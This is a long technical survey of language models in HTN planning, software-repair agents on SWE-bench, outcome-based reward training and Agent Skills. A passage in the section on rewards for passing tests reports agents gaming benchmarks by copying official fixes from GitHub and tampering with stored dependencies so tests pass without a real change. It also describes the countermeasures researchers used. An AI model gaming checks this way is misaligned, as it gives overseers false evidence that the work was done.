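Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN with GPT-4 Turbo in three domains: package delivery, a household robot that cleans and organizes rooms, and a drone that looks for survivors after a disaster. For each domain, they made one problem that involved every compound task. They then removed either one method at a time or all the methods for one task, and ran ChatHTN five times on each version because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice.

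ChatHTN solved every version within the five attempts. Some versions needed no help from ChatGPT, because the missing method covered only a special case, such as a package that has already arrived. Most of the others took one or two calls to ChatGPT. The hardest version lacked a method for the top-level delivery task, so ChatGPT had to plan the whole trip, and it succeeded only on the fifth attempt.

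A control experiment used versions of the problems altered to have no solution. ChatGPT proposed plans anyway, and ChatHTN rejected all of them. The soundness argument implies these rejections, so the control mainly tests the software. Tuning and testing cost about $30 per domain.

These tests used only one problem per domain, so they show that ChatHTN can fill a gap but give little evidence of how often it will. They are also a weak test of larger gaps, because a designer had already written all but one or two of the methods.

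### Storing the model's answers

The original ChatHTN doesn't store ChatGPT's answers, so it has to query ChatGPT again the next time a plan needs a flight. In November 2025, Xu and Muñoz-Avila changed it to store each verified answer as a method. They generalize the method with goal regression and variables, as HTN-MAKER does. In their example, ChatGPT generates the steps for a drone to rescue a survivor called Maria. The planner then uses the stored method to plan John's rescue. Applying the method takes a few hundred nanoseconds, compared with several seconds for a call to ChatGPT.

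They tested this on ten random problems in package delivery and ten in search and rescue, again removing one method at a time. Storing methods reduced calls to ChatGPT and solved as many problems as before, sometimes more. The improvement makes sense because each call is another chance for it to make a mistake. The experiments cost over $300.

Success rates were low when the missing method was at the top of the hierarchy, since ChatGPT then had to write a long sequence of actions without a mistake. The stored methods were also inflexible. If ChatGPT had planned for a location with two survivors, the planner learned a method for rescuing exactly two. For three survivors, it had to call ChatGPT again and store another method. The hand-written method rescues one survivor and then repeats the task, so it works for any number.

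A second successor, from October 2026, begins with no methods, and its model can return compound tasks as well as actions. Xu and Muñoz-Avila compared three ways for the planner to acquire methods: calling the model whenever it got stuck on a test problem, preparing with exercises from the model, and preparing with exercises chosen by a human expert.

To produce the exercises automatically, the model solves a small random problem and marks which actions accomplish which task. A program checks the solution and splits it into exercises. A delivery between two cities becomes four: the truck leg to the airport, the flight, the truck leg from the other airport, and the whole delivery. The planner practices the smaller tasks first, so it has methods for them by the time it attempts the delivery.

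| Way of learning | Delivery, and search and rescue | Factory and "Mystery" |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | Worked at all problem sizes | Failed on medium and large problems |
| Model-generated exercises | Worked, but used more tokens in total than learning on demand | Learned most of the methods and asked the model about the rest |
| Expert-chosen exercises | No model calls during the tests | No model calls during the tests |

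Tokens are the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. Mystery is the delivery domain with its usual words, such as "truck", replaced by random ones. The logic is the same, so the failures there suggest that the model had relied on familiar vocabulary.

Learning on demand failed because the model proposed breakdowns that were "locally valid but globally flawed". Suppose two trucks could take a package to the airport, each has fuel for only one more trip, and only one of them can reach a second package. If the model picks that truck for the first package, the package arrives and the verifier's check passes, but the second package is stranded. The problem shows up only later, when the planner can't continue, and the planner can't identify which earlier choice caused it. It has to back up one step at a time, calling the model again as it goes. In Factory and Mystery, it used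 up its limit of 30 calls.

Verifiers can't prevent this because they check only what a task has achieved, not what it has made impossible. The exercises help because each comes from a solution that worked to the end, so every piece belongs to at least one complete plan.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila conclude that model-generated exercises substantially reduce the number of tokens used in learning. Their results support this only for the two harder domains, since in the easier ones the preparation used more tokens than it saved. The expert's exercises worked best in every domain but required considerable human effort. With this approach, a person doesn't write any methods but influences them by choosing what the planner practices and writing the annotations.

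### A hitchhiking plan that passes the check

None of the ChatHTN papers discusses a plan that works but that the author would reject. We have to infer from the algorithm how ChatHTN would handle such a plan, and the 1998 travel domain is a convenient test.

Suppose the author annotates "travel" with the effect that the agent is at its destination. The buses and trains are on strike, so neither of the author's methods works. ChatHTN sends the model the task and all the operators, including hitchhiking. The model outputs a single action, hitchhiking to San Francisco. The action is possible and gets the agent to San Francisco, so the plan passes verification and ChatHTN returns it. If the buses were running but the agent had no money, a plan to ride without a ticket would also pass.

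The verifier checks a task's effects, whereas the parse criterion requires a plan to come from the author's methods. ChatHTN gives up the parse criterion wherever the model fills in for a missing method. In 1998, the author could exclude hitchhiking by not writing a method for it, but ChatHTN calls the model when a method is missing.

To exclude hitchhiking, the annotator would have to express the exclusion in facts that the verifier can check. The remedy for fare dodging in HTN-MAKER, adding a ticket to the effects of "travel", also rules out plain hitchhiking. But if a station sells tickets, the model could have the agent buy one and then hitchhike. A stricter option is to make the hitchhiking operator record that the agent has hitchhiked on this trip, and to require for "travel" that this fact be false. A programmer could also leave hitchhiking out of the list of operators that ChatHTN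 sends to the model.

Any of these takes a minute, but someone first has to think of hitchhiking and every other action in the domain that could achieve a task in an unwanted way, which the 1998 author didn't have to do.

Storing the plan as a method makes the problem worse. Hitchhiking doesn't depend on a strike, so goal regression leaves the strike out of the new method's preconditions. Once variables replace the constants, the method applies to travel between any two cities on any day. Hitchhiking remains a fallback if the planner tries new methods last, but becomes the default if it tries them first.

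As with HTN-MAKER, the plan would now satisfy the parse criterion. A later check against the library wouldn't reveal that the author never approved of hitchhiking, unless the library recorded who wrote each method. But storing the method lets the author read it and delete it, while a breakdown that the planner uses once and discards is harder to find.

### Letting the model write everything, or only search advice

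In ChatHTN, a person writes the operators and annotations, and the model's output has to conform to them. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, tested having a model write the whole domain. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash plain-English descriptions of 2,270 planning problems and asked for a complete set of tasks, methods and operators for each. Their software, L2HP, turned the answers into files for a planner. They also had the model write non-hierarchical versions for comparison.

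| Result | Non-hierarchical | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| L2HP could read the answer | 757 (33%) | 903 (40%) |
| The files had valid syntax | 461 (20%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| The planner found a plan | 401 (18%) | 17 (0.7%) |

The hierarchical results are very poor, but the test was hard. The descriptions contained no hierarchy, so the model had to invent one. It was a fast, inexpensive model that would have benefited from help, but it got only one attempt and no error messages. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) adds validation and repair for non-hierarchical domains, and the same approach would probably catch many of the syntax errors in hierarchical ones.

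A domain can still be wrong after its syntax is repaired. In one of Puerta-Merino and colleagues' examples, the method for moving a block to the table leaves out the step that takes the block off the pile. The planner can still find a plan, though probably an incomplete one. The researchers know of no reliable way to check automatically whether a domain represents the intended problem. Verifier tasks wouldn't help much, because the model would also have written the effects they check.

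Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, give language models a much smaller role than ChatHTN does. They keep the designer's methods and have models write only heuristics, functions that estimate how much work remains. A planner uses these estimates to decide which options to explore first. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a heuristic for a domain in which cranes and trucks move stacked crates. The heuristic counts the crates on top of the one that has to move and adds four actions to its estimate for each, to lift, load, unload and drop it.

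A bad heuristic can slow this planner down, but it can't make the planner discard an option altogether, and it can't make a plan valid if the author's methods exclude it. In the travel domain, a heuristic could make the planner try trains before buses, much like the sorting rules in SHOP2, but it couldn't make the planner choose hitchhiking, because no method includes it.

The heuristics were useful despite this limited role. With them, the planner solved 143 of 180 problems across seven domains, compared with 132 and 130 with two standard heuristics. The count of 143 slightly favors the planner, because Meneguzzi and colleagues chose one model and one search algorithm per domain in advance but counted a problem as solved if any of that model's programs solved it. When the best model and algorithm were picked for each problem in hindsight, the planner solved 155, about as many as PANDA, a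 leading HTN planner, which solved 153.

The models also wrote a lot of unusable code. Of 928 programs, 365 failed a basic check, usually because they didn't fit the planner's interface. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced nothing usable in five of the six domains where they were tried. Programs that crash are easier to catch and discard than plausible methods with a missing step, which may go unnoticed for a long time.

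### Critics for correctness and for preferences

Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote the 1998 travel paper, has proposed another way to combine language models with checks. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes an entire plan and a set of critics examines it. If the critics find problems, a controller combines their feedback into a new prompt and the model generates another plan.

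*Hard critics* check whether a plan is correct, including whether each action is possible and whether the plan stays within its time and resources. The program VAL, for example, runs a plan step by step against a formal description of the domain. *Soft critics* check things like style, whether people would understand the plan, and whether it fits their preferences. A language model may act as a soft critic, but not as a hard critic if the system is to guarantee correctness.

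ChatHTN's verifiers work like hard critics that can only accept or reject. In LLM-Modulo, critics can also explain what is wrong or suggest a fix. With VAL's feedback, a language model solved 82% of problems in Blocks World within 15 rounds and 70% in a delivery domain, but only about 10% in a version of Blocks World with misleading names. On a travel-planning benchmark, where GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, critics for constraints such as the user's budget raised the success rate about sixfold.

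Preference critics could object to hitchhiking, but LLM-Modulo counts a plan as valid once all the hard critics accept it, so a soft critic's objection doesn't have to stop the plan. A designer who wants to exclude hitchhiking would need to make that rule a hard critic. The parse criterion could also be a hard critic that rejects any plan the author's methods couldn't produce. This would bring back the limits of 1998 and their inflexibility, because the model could search only among plans that an HTN planner could have found.

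LLM-Modulo has one clear advantage over the 1998 design, which treated the domain writer's intent as the user's. Domain experts help build the critics once per domain, but end users help complete the description of each problem, so the student with ten dollars could ask for the cheapest trip and say that hitchhiking is fine. Whether this makes any difference depends on which critics the designer lets the student switch off.

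The model can also help write the critics. In the travel-planning study, it listed the kinds of critic the task needed, with light human supervision. This saves work, but if the list omits a problem such as hitchhiking, no critic will catch it in a later plan.

### How well current models plan

Kambhampati and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves. The evidence for this was strong at the time. Only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked in their tests, and models did much worse when the researchers disguised the names of objects and actions. Having a model criticize its own answers could lower the success rate, because the model rejected correct answers along with wrong ones.

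The first half of the claim is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and conventional planners on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from a planning competition. The models had to write complete plans without tools, and VAL checked the plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. A second round replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a conventional planner.

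| Planner or model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (a standard planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Many of these problems are much harder than the ones GPT-4 failed. Some involve hundreds of blocks, and GPT-5 wrote one correct plan with 1,729 steps. In four of the domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle behind the random names, so memory may have helped there. In the other four it never recognized the puzzle, but it solved only seven fewer problems in total when the names changed, so its success there is hard to explain as recall.

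The claim still appears in the planning literature. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) repeats that language models cannot plan in the traditional sense. Meneguzzi and colleagues write that language models perform poorly as planners, although two of the co-authors, Corrêa and Pereira, also produced the results in the table.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of the premise, that models can't plan reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems. It was much worse than the conventional planners at some kinds of problem. For example, it solved 16 of the 45 Mars rover problems, while LAMA solved 34. Scorpion Maidu failed on even more problems overall, but a conventional planner that fails returns no plan, whereas a language model may return one that doesn't work. Without VAL, nobody would know which of the model's plans to trust. The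 models also need far more computing power than the planners.

Language models may be especially weak at recognizing that a goal can't be reached. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten unsolvable problems among its 50. The systems it tested recognized them in only 9% of attempts and otherwise went ahead with a plan. When the models acted step by step, they checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and the best success rate on solvable problems fell from 78% to 40%. Adding a critic that used the same model didn't help. But the researchers deliberately chose older models that don't reason at length before answering, such as GPT-4o, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to current models.

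Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar weakness in newer but fairly small models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger size and longer reasoning made the models better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but did little to help them judge whether a goal can still be reached. This matches the dead ends in ChatHTN's second successor, where each step looked fine but the plan as a whole couldn't work. Nobody has run the same test on a model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose long plans suggest that it avoids dead ends more often.

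A stronger model would probably fill ChatHTN's gaps with fewer calls and need hard critics less often to catch plans that don't work. Plans that work but are unwanted are a separate problem. All of these studies count a plan as correct if it reaches the goal, so hitchhiking to San Francisco would count as correct, and a better planner is more likely to generate that plan.

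## Repairing software: a fixed pipeline or an agent that plans its own steps

In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divided systems built on language models into workflows and agents. In a workflow, the models and their tools follow "predefined code paths", so a programmer decides the order of the steps. In an agent, the model directs its own process and chooses its tools. In HTN terms, a workflow is roughly a single method whose subtasks a language model carries out, and an agent has no methods.

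Software repair allows a good comparison of fixed pipelines and agents because people have built both for the same job and scored them the same way. SWE-bench, the best-known test, takes its 2,294 tasks from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The system gets the report and the project's code and must produce a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs tests that the system hasn't seen. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. Most of the results below come from two smaller versions of SWE-bench. Lite has 300 tasks, and Verified has 500 that people checked for clarity and fairness.

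### Three stages in a fixed order

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether this job needs an agent at all. They thought that a model choosing its own actions could easily get confused, and that one wrong step would affect all the later ones. An agent might also take 30 or 40 turns, which makes it hard to find the turn where it went wrong. Their program, Agentless, instead puts every bug through the same three stages, using GPT-4o:

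1. To locate the bug, the model reads the names of the project's files and folders and lists the suspicious ones. A similarity search adds files whose code resembles the report. The model then reads an outline of the top three files, picks out classes and functions, reads those in full and chooses where to edit. It makes this last choice four times.
2. To repair the bug, it writes ten patches for each of the four choices, or 40 in total.
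3. To validate the patches, it writes 40 tests meant to reproduce the bug. Agentless discards any that don't show the bug in the original code and keeps the most common of the rest. It runs the project's existing tests on every patch, keeps the patches that break the fewest, and prefers those that also pass the new test. If several are left, it submits the most common one.

The model makes many decisions here, including which file to change, but it can't reorder the stages or go back to an earlier one. Xia and colleagues proposed the subgoals and set the limits.

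Control over judging patches is more mixed, because the program runs the tests but the model writes one of them. For 213 of the 300 bugs in Lite, Agentless produced a test that appeared to reproduce the bug. The developers' own fixes passed only 94 of those tests.

### A model that chooses each step

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, focused on the tools instead. Their agent issues one command at a time to search the project, view a file 100 lines at a time, replace lines, run programs, or submit its patch when it considers the work finished. The editor rejects changes that introduce syntax errors. With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of the tasks in Lite, compared with 11% using an ordinary command line.

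The runs followed a similar pattern, although nobody had programmed a sequence of stages. The model began by reproducing the bug or searching for its location, and from about the fifth turn it mostly alternated between editing code and running it. This is close to the breakdown that Xia and colleagues wrote. The model didn't devise the pattern entirely on its own, because its prompt included a worked demonstration. A later prompt for SWE-agent lists five steps, any of which the model can skip or repeat: read the relevant code, reproduce the error, edit, rerun the script, and consider edge cases.

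### One bug in both designs

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, tried both designs on the same bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's Symbol objects should have a fixed set of attributes. Python enforces this only if every parent class of Symbol includes a certain declaration. Otherwise each object also gets a dictionary that can hold any attribute. Symbol objects gained such a dictionary in version 1.7. The person who reported the bug guessed that some parent class had lost its declaration, but didn't know which.

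The fixed pipeline made 40 attempts, and none located the right file. Most chose the file that defines Symbol, a sensible guess because the bug report is about Symbol. The pipeline couldn't recover from this error, because the repair stage edited the wrong file and the validation stage could only choose among 40 wrong patches. Even if every patch fails the new test, Agentless falls back on the project's existing tests and still submits a patch.

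The free agent wrote a short script to check whether the dictionary existed. Its first fix was wrong too, and it found this out when it reran the script and the dictionary was still there. It then wrote a second script that checked each of Symbol's parent classes for the declaration and found that a class called Printable didn't have it. The agent added one line to that class's file and reran the first script, which now gave the expected result.

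The agent solved the problem by setting itself the subgoal of checking every parent class. It came up with this subgoal only after its first fix had failed, and none of Agentless's stages includes it. But being able to retry wasn't enough. Yang, Wang and colleagues compared four agents with different amounts of training. All four reran the script and found that their first fix was wrong, but three kept switching between wrong files.

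A designer can also let a fixed pipeline return to earlier steps. *PatchPilot* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a fixed workflow but adds a refinement stage, which uses failed tests to improve the best patch or revise the estimate of where the bug is. This might have rescued the SymPy repair. The stage handles only the kind of failure its designers expected, but it is easy to expect that a first patch may fail.

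### Scores and costs, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the fixed pipeline solved more tasks than SWE-agent and cost less. Xia and colleagues reported that Agentless solved 32% of Lite at $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent solved 18% to 23%, depending on the model, at $1.62 to $2.53. (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues reported $1.67 per task for SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo, but they averaged only over solved tasks, which tend to finish sooner.) Some commercial tools solved more than Agentless, up to 43%, but most of their makers didn't publish how the tools worked.

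The next table shows results on Verified. The GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures come from a survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), and the last three rows come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard last updated in September 2026. Mini-SWE-agent is a simpler successor to SWE-agent whose only tool is the command line.

| Design | Model | Solved | Cost per task |
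|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | not given |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 38.8% | not given |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | not given |
| SWE-agent with extra tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2% | not given |
| Fixed pipeline | Kimi-Dev | 60.4% | not given |
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | $0.10 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 |

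Agents that plan their own steps now solve nearly every task on this test, and some cost much less per task than Agentless did. Stronger models explain most of the change. The leaderboard includes no fixed pipeline with a 2026 model, so it can't show how much the design still matters. Some direct evidence comes from *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which introduced a harder benchmark. It tried Agentless, found that it had trouble with bugs that required edits in several files, and used SWE-agent instead.

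Harnesses have become simpler as well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extra tools added about ten percentage points. With GPT-5.5, the bare command line solved more tasks than OpenAI's own Codex harness, which solved 76.4%, though Codex cost about half as much per task. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, suggests that the first few tools raise the success rate steeply, after which more engineering mostly improves things like safety and ease of use. The paper presents this as an intuition rather than a formal hypothesis, but the GPT-5.5 figures fit it.

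The scores on Verified are probably somewhat inflated. OpenAI stopped reporting its models' scores on it in February 2026, partly because it found evidence that models had seen the problems in training. But free agents also do very well on a more carefully controlled benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and blocked the agents' internet access. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remained.

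### Training on the stages, then removing them

Yang, Wang and colleagues trained Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first for a fixed pipeline and then as an agent that plans its own steps. In the pipeline, the model has two roles, fixing bugs and writing tests that reproduce them. In each role, it finds the right file and then edits it.

The training began with about 150 billion tokens, including millions of real bug reports and code changes that the team had partly rearranged into Agentless's format. The model then learned from examples of another model's reasoning. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train it on the editing step. A patch received a reward of 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. A test received 1 if it failed on the original code and passed after the real fix was applied.

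To repair a bug, the finished pipeline generates 40 patches and 40 tests and runs them against each other. Each patch's score is

(share of failing tests that it fixes) + (share of passing tests that it leaves passing),

and the pipeline submits the patch with the highest score. This solved 60.4% of Verified, compared with 48.0% when the pipeline generated only one patch and one test.

The team then trained the model to work as an agent that plans its own steps, using 5,016 recorded runs of SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent solved 48.6% of Verified in a single attempt, about equal to the pipeline's 48.0%, which is a fairer comparison than its 60.4%. The agent gained more from repeated attempts. At least one of ten attempts succeeded on 74.0% of the tasks, while the pipeline needed 30 attempts to reach about the same level.

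The earlier training on fixed stages helped the agent. After it, the model needed only 100 recorded runs to do as well as the base model did after all 5,016. Over three passes through the benchmark, the agent's first completed fix was also correct more often, 605 times compared with 484 for an agent built on the base model.

So the designers' decomposition had survived in some form, but it no longer worked like a method. A programmer can read or delete Agentless's instruction to locate files before functions, but the Kimi-Dev agent has no such instruction. To learn which stage the agent was in, Yang, Wang and colleagues had another language model read the transcripts and label each turn with one of the five steps in SWE-agent's prompt. The labels describe what the agent did on those bugs but don't guarantee that it will do the same on the next one. HTN-MAKER's methods were also learned, but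 a person could open one and correct it. Changing how the Kimi-Dev agent behaves means changing the prompt or training it again, and neither is sure to work.

It's also hard to say whose decomposition the agent learned, because training blended what came from Agentless, from the programmers whose code changes were in the training data, and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recorded runs. An HTN library, by contrast, can record who wrote each method.

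Fixed stages are still useful for training because each stage is a short task whose result a program can check. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) therefore uses a simplified version of Agentless to focus reinforcement learning on writing the patch.

### What a reward for passing tests constrains

Kimi-Dev's reinforcement learning used only the final test result, with no reward for following a particular process. Let R be 1 if an attempt passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more or less likely, according to

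A = R − (average R over several attempts at the same problem).

Suppose the model makes ten attempts and four of them pass. The average is 0.4, so each successful attempt gets 0.6 and each failure gets −0.4. That number applies to every step in the attempt, so if a successful attempt included a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour along with the line that fixed the bug.

Over many attempts this partly evens out, because pointless detours also turn up in failures, while steps that help the tests pass turn up more often in successes. Rewarding outcomes therefore influences intermediate steps, but only through those steps' effect on the result. If two ways of passing the tests are equally reliable, the reward doesn't favor either. Kimi-Dev's designers applied this training to single responses, but the same reasoning holds for an agent that takes 50 turns.

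Dan and colleagues found several ways for agents to pass tests without solving the task. One frontier model had copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351. Some agents that couldn't download a fix tampered with stored copies of the project's software dependencies. The tests then passed, although the patch didn't contain the change. These were evaluations rather than training runs, but if the same tests had supplied the reward, each trick would have earned a 1.

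Copying the fix, like hitchhiking to San Francisco, passes a test that checks only whether the goal was reached. Dan and colleagues responded by cutting off the agents' network access, except to the model itself, and running the final tests on a fresh copy of the project with only the patch applied. These limits stop these particular tricks without prescribing how to fix a bug.

The tests can also fail to match the goal. In one task that Dan and colleagues removed, a cache that never stored anything would have passed. In another, the tests required the program to drop ".app" from a name, a requirement missing from the instructions. Whoever writes the tests decides what counts as correct, and a model trained on them learns to satisfy them even where they are mistaken.

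A designer could also reward good intermediate steps, such as reproducing the bug before editing the code. But then someone has to decide which steps are good, as the domain author used to do.

### Lead models that assign subtasks

In a design Anthropic calls "orchestrator-workers", a lead model breaks up the task, gives each piece to a worker model and combines the results. Anthropic recommends it when nobody can predict the subtasks, as in a code change that might affect two files or twenty.

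The lead model assigns each worker's task, so its role is much the same as the domain author's in HTN planning. But it writes each breakdown for one occasion, and no one checks the breakdown beforehand unless the designers add a review. The lead model usually judges the results too, often from the workers' own summaries.

Chen, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution*, criticize this arrangement because the lead model may pass a mistake in one worker's summary on to the others. If the bug report is vague, the lead model may also start several workers without a clear objective, which wastes money. In SWE-Bench Pro, 41% of reports don't name the faulty file or function.

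Models have also rarely delegated on their own initiative. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, built a system in which the model writes the program that controls its own turns, including any calls to other copies of itself. On coding tasks, agents tried delegating only twice, and both attempts probably did more harm than good. GPT-5.4 could delegate when the task was explicitly about delegation. In one such game, it collected three sealed bids from copies of itself and picked the highest in all eight trials. When the copies had to run in parallel with the lead model, GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 9 of 24 trials across three games. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22, so this weakness may not last.

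### What is still worth fixing in advance

The usual arguments for a fixed pipeline are that it is predictable, cheap and easy to audit. Predictability is the strongest of these. Li, Tang and colleagues point out that every decision a model makes adds randomness, and they report that PatchPilot gave more stable results than OpenHands, a leading free agent at the time. They concede that a free agent is better if the only aim is to fix as many bugs as possible. The cost argument was convincing in 2024 but is much weaker now that a free agent can solve 96% of Verified for ten cents a task.

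It is less clear which design is easier to audit. In a pipeline, a person can check each stage's output and see, for instance, that the SymPy repair went wrong when the model chose a file. But Yang, Wang and colleagues note that errors in a pipeline can be hard to monitor because they occur inside one long stretch of reasoning. An agent that plans its own steps at least leaves a record of the commands it ran.

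The best recent evidence for structure set by designers is Chen and colleagues' system, iCAT-agent. It first checks the bug report against four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report names the faulty file. If any answer is no, an "explorer" searches the code before any repair is attempted. A "patch editor" and a "validator" then work side by side. The editor receives the pass-or-fail result but not the tests, so it can't tailor the patch to them. With GPT-5.4, iCAT-agent solved 67.4% of the original SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 59.1% for mini-SWE-agent and about 61% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It cost $1.49 per task, compared with $2.67 for Claude Code.

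This structure differs from Agentless's in that the model chooses its own steps within each role. The designers mainly specified each role's task and what information it sees, and above all they separated proposing a patch from judging it. Newer models score so close to 100% on the repaired benchmark that it leaves little room to show whether such a design still helps them.

Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends trying a single agent first, with the steps written into its prompt, and building a workflow only if the agent can't do the task reliably. The designer's steps are then advice at first, much like the written procedures that agents can load as Agent Skills. That is probably enough for most bugs, since a sentence in the prompt will usually get an agent to rerun the tests before it submits a patch. But if a company has to guarantee that no untested patch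 is released, a programmer still needs to build the test step into the code.

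## Agent Skills: procedures written by experts and by models

When an agent does many kinds of work, putting written steps for all of them in its prompt fills it with advice irrelevant to the current task. Agent Skills solve this by keeping each procedure in its own folder, which the agent loads when a task seems to call for it. The folder holds written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced the format that October, and the company made it an open standard in December. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI added skills to its Codex documentation the same month. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills, compared with 37,000 in January 2026.

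### A skill compared with an HTN method

A skill's main file begins with a name and a one-line description, then gives instructions in ordinary prose. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, the agent at first loads only the names and descriptions. If a skill seems relevant, the agent opens that skill's main file.

A courier firm might write a skill with the description "use when sending a package to another city". The instructions could be to truck the package to the local airport, fly it with one of two approved airlines, and truck it to its destination. An HTN author would put nearly the same steps into a method, but the two would work differently:

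| Part | HTN method | Agent Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The planner matches the task's name and tests the method's preconditions | The model compares the request with a one-line description |
| Steps | Subtasks and actions that the planner can expand and simulate | Prose that the model interprets, sometimes with scripts |
| Binding force | The planner can't perform the task in any other way | The model may ignore the skill, misread it or depart from it |

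An HTN planner can't plan a flight if its library has no method for flying, but an agent with no skill for flying still books the flight, choosing the steps itself.

Scripts limit the model's choices somewhat, because a script runs its steps in a fixed order once the model starts it. But the model decides whether to start it, and most skills have no scripts. Of the 767,430 skills that Li and colleagues could download, about 60% consisted of a single file of instructions. The standard also has a field for listing the tools a skill may use. According to the documentation Willison quotes, the field is experimental and support for it may vary between agents. Even when an agent enforces the list, the list doesn't set the order in which the tools are used.

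### What expert-written skills add

SkillsBench measures how much skills help. The organizers chose its 87 tasks from 400 that volunteers submitted. The tasks cover eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering, and 81 of them would take a human specialist at least an hour. Each task comes with a request written by a person, the necessary data, a reference solution, and a program that checks the result. It also comes with one or more skills, which the volunteers took from public collections or wrote from their own experience. A skill must apply to a whole class of problems and must not contain the answer to the task. The request never mentions which skill to use.

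Li and colleagues ran every task three times with its skills and three times without, using 18 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 9,396 runs. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Because the combinations started from different levels, Li and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

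g = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without).

GPT-5.5 in Codex went from 46.8% to 66.5%, so g = 0.197 / 0.532, or 37%. The average was 25.5%.

One task asks the agent to find places at risk of flooding from records of river flow. Without the skill, agents improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the method the US Geological Survey uses, which fits a particular probability distribution to past floods, and gave the function calls for it. With the skill, the pass rate rose to 68.5%. Gains from skills were smallest in software engineering (11.6 points) and mathematics (9.7), presumably because the models had already learned more of the procedures.

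The average gain is probably larger than most users would see, because the organizers rejected tasks that skills didn't make easier and took skills from the top quarter by quality. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the organizers' scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. Some of the most useful ones also specified the exact file format that the checking program required, so part of the gain came from knowing that format.

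Across all 18 combinations, the models opened the skills in about 73% of the runs in which skills were available, with rates from 46% to 99%. Claude's training covered the Agent Skills format, yet Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code didn't open the task's skills in almost a third of its runs.

Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not what limits performance. That fits most combinations of model and harness, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands, which opened the skills in only 54% of its runs. It passed 68.7% of the runs in which it opened them, which implies a pass rate of about 34% in the rest, the same as when it had no skills. In Google's harness, Gemini CLI, the same model opened the skills 90% of the time and gained more from them. The tasks on which it opened a skill may have differed from the others, but the results are what one would expect if an unopened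 skill has no effect.

### Skills that a model writes for itself

Li and colleagues also had models write the skills, using three of the combinations. For each task, a "creator" received the request, the data and Anthropic's skill for writing skills. It was told to write skills for this type of task without solving the task directly. A fresh "solver" then attempted the task with only the creator's skills.

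| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The expert-written skills added between 18.2 and 24.8 points, while the self-written ones cost between 8.1 and 11.5.

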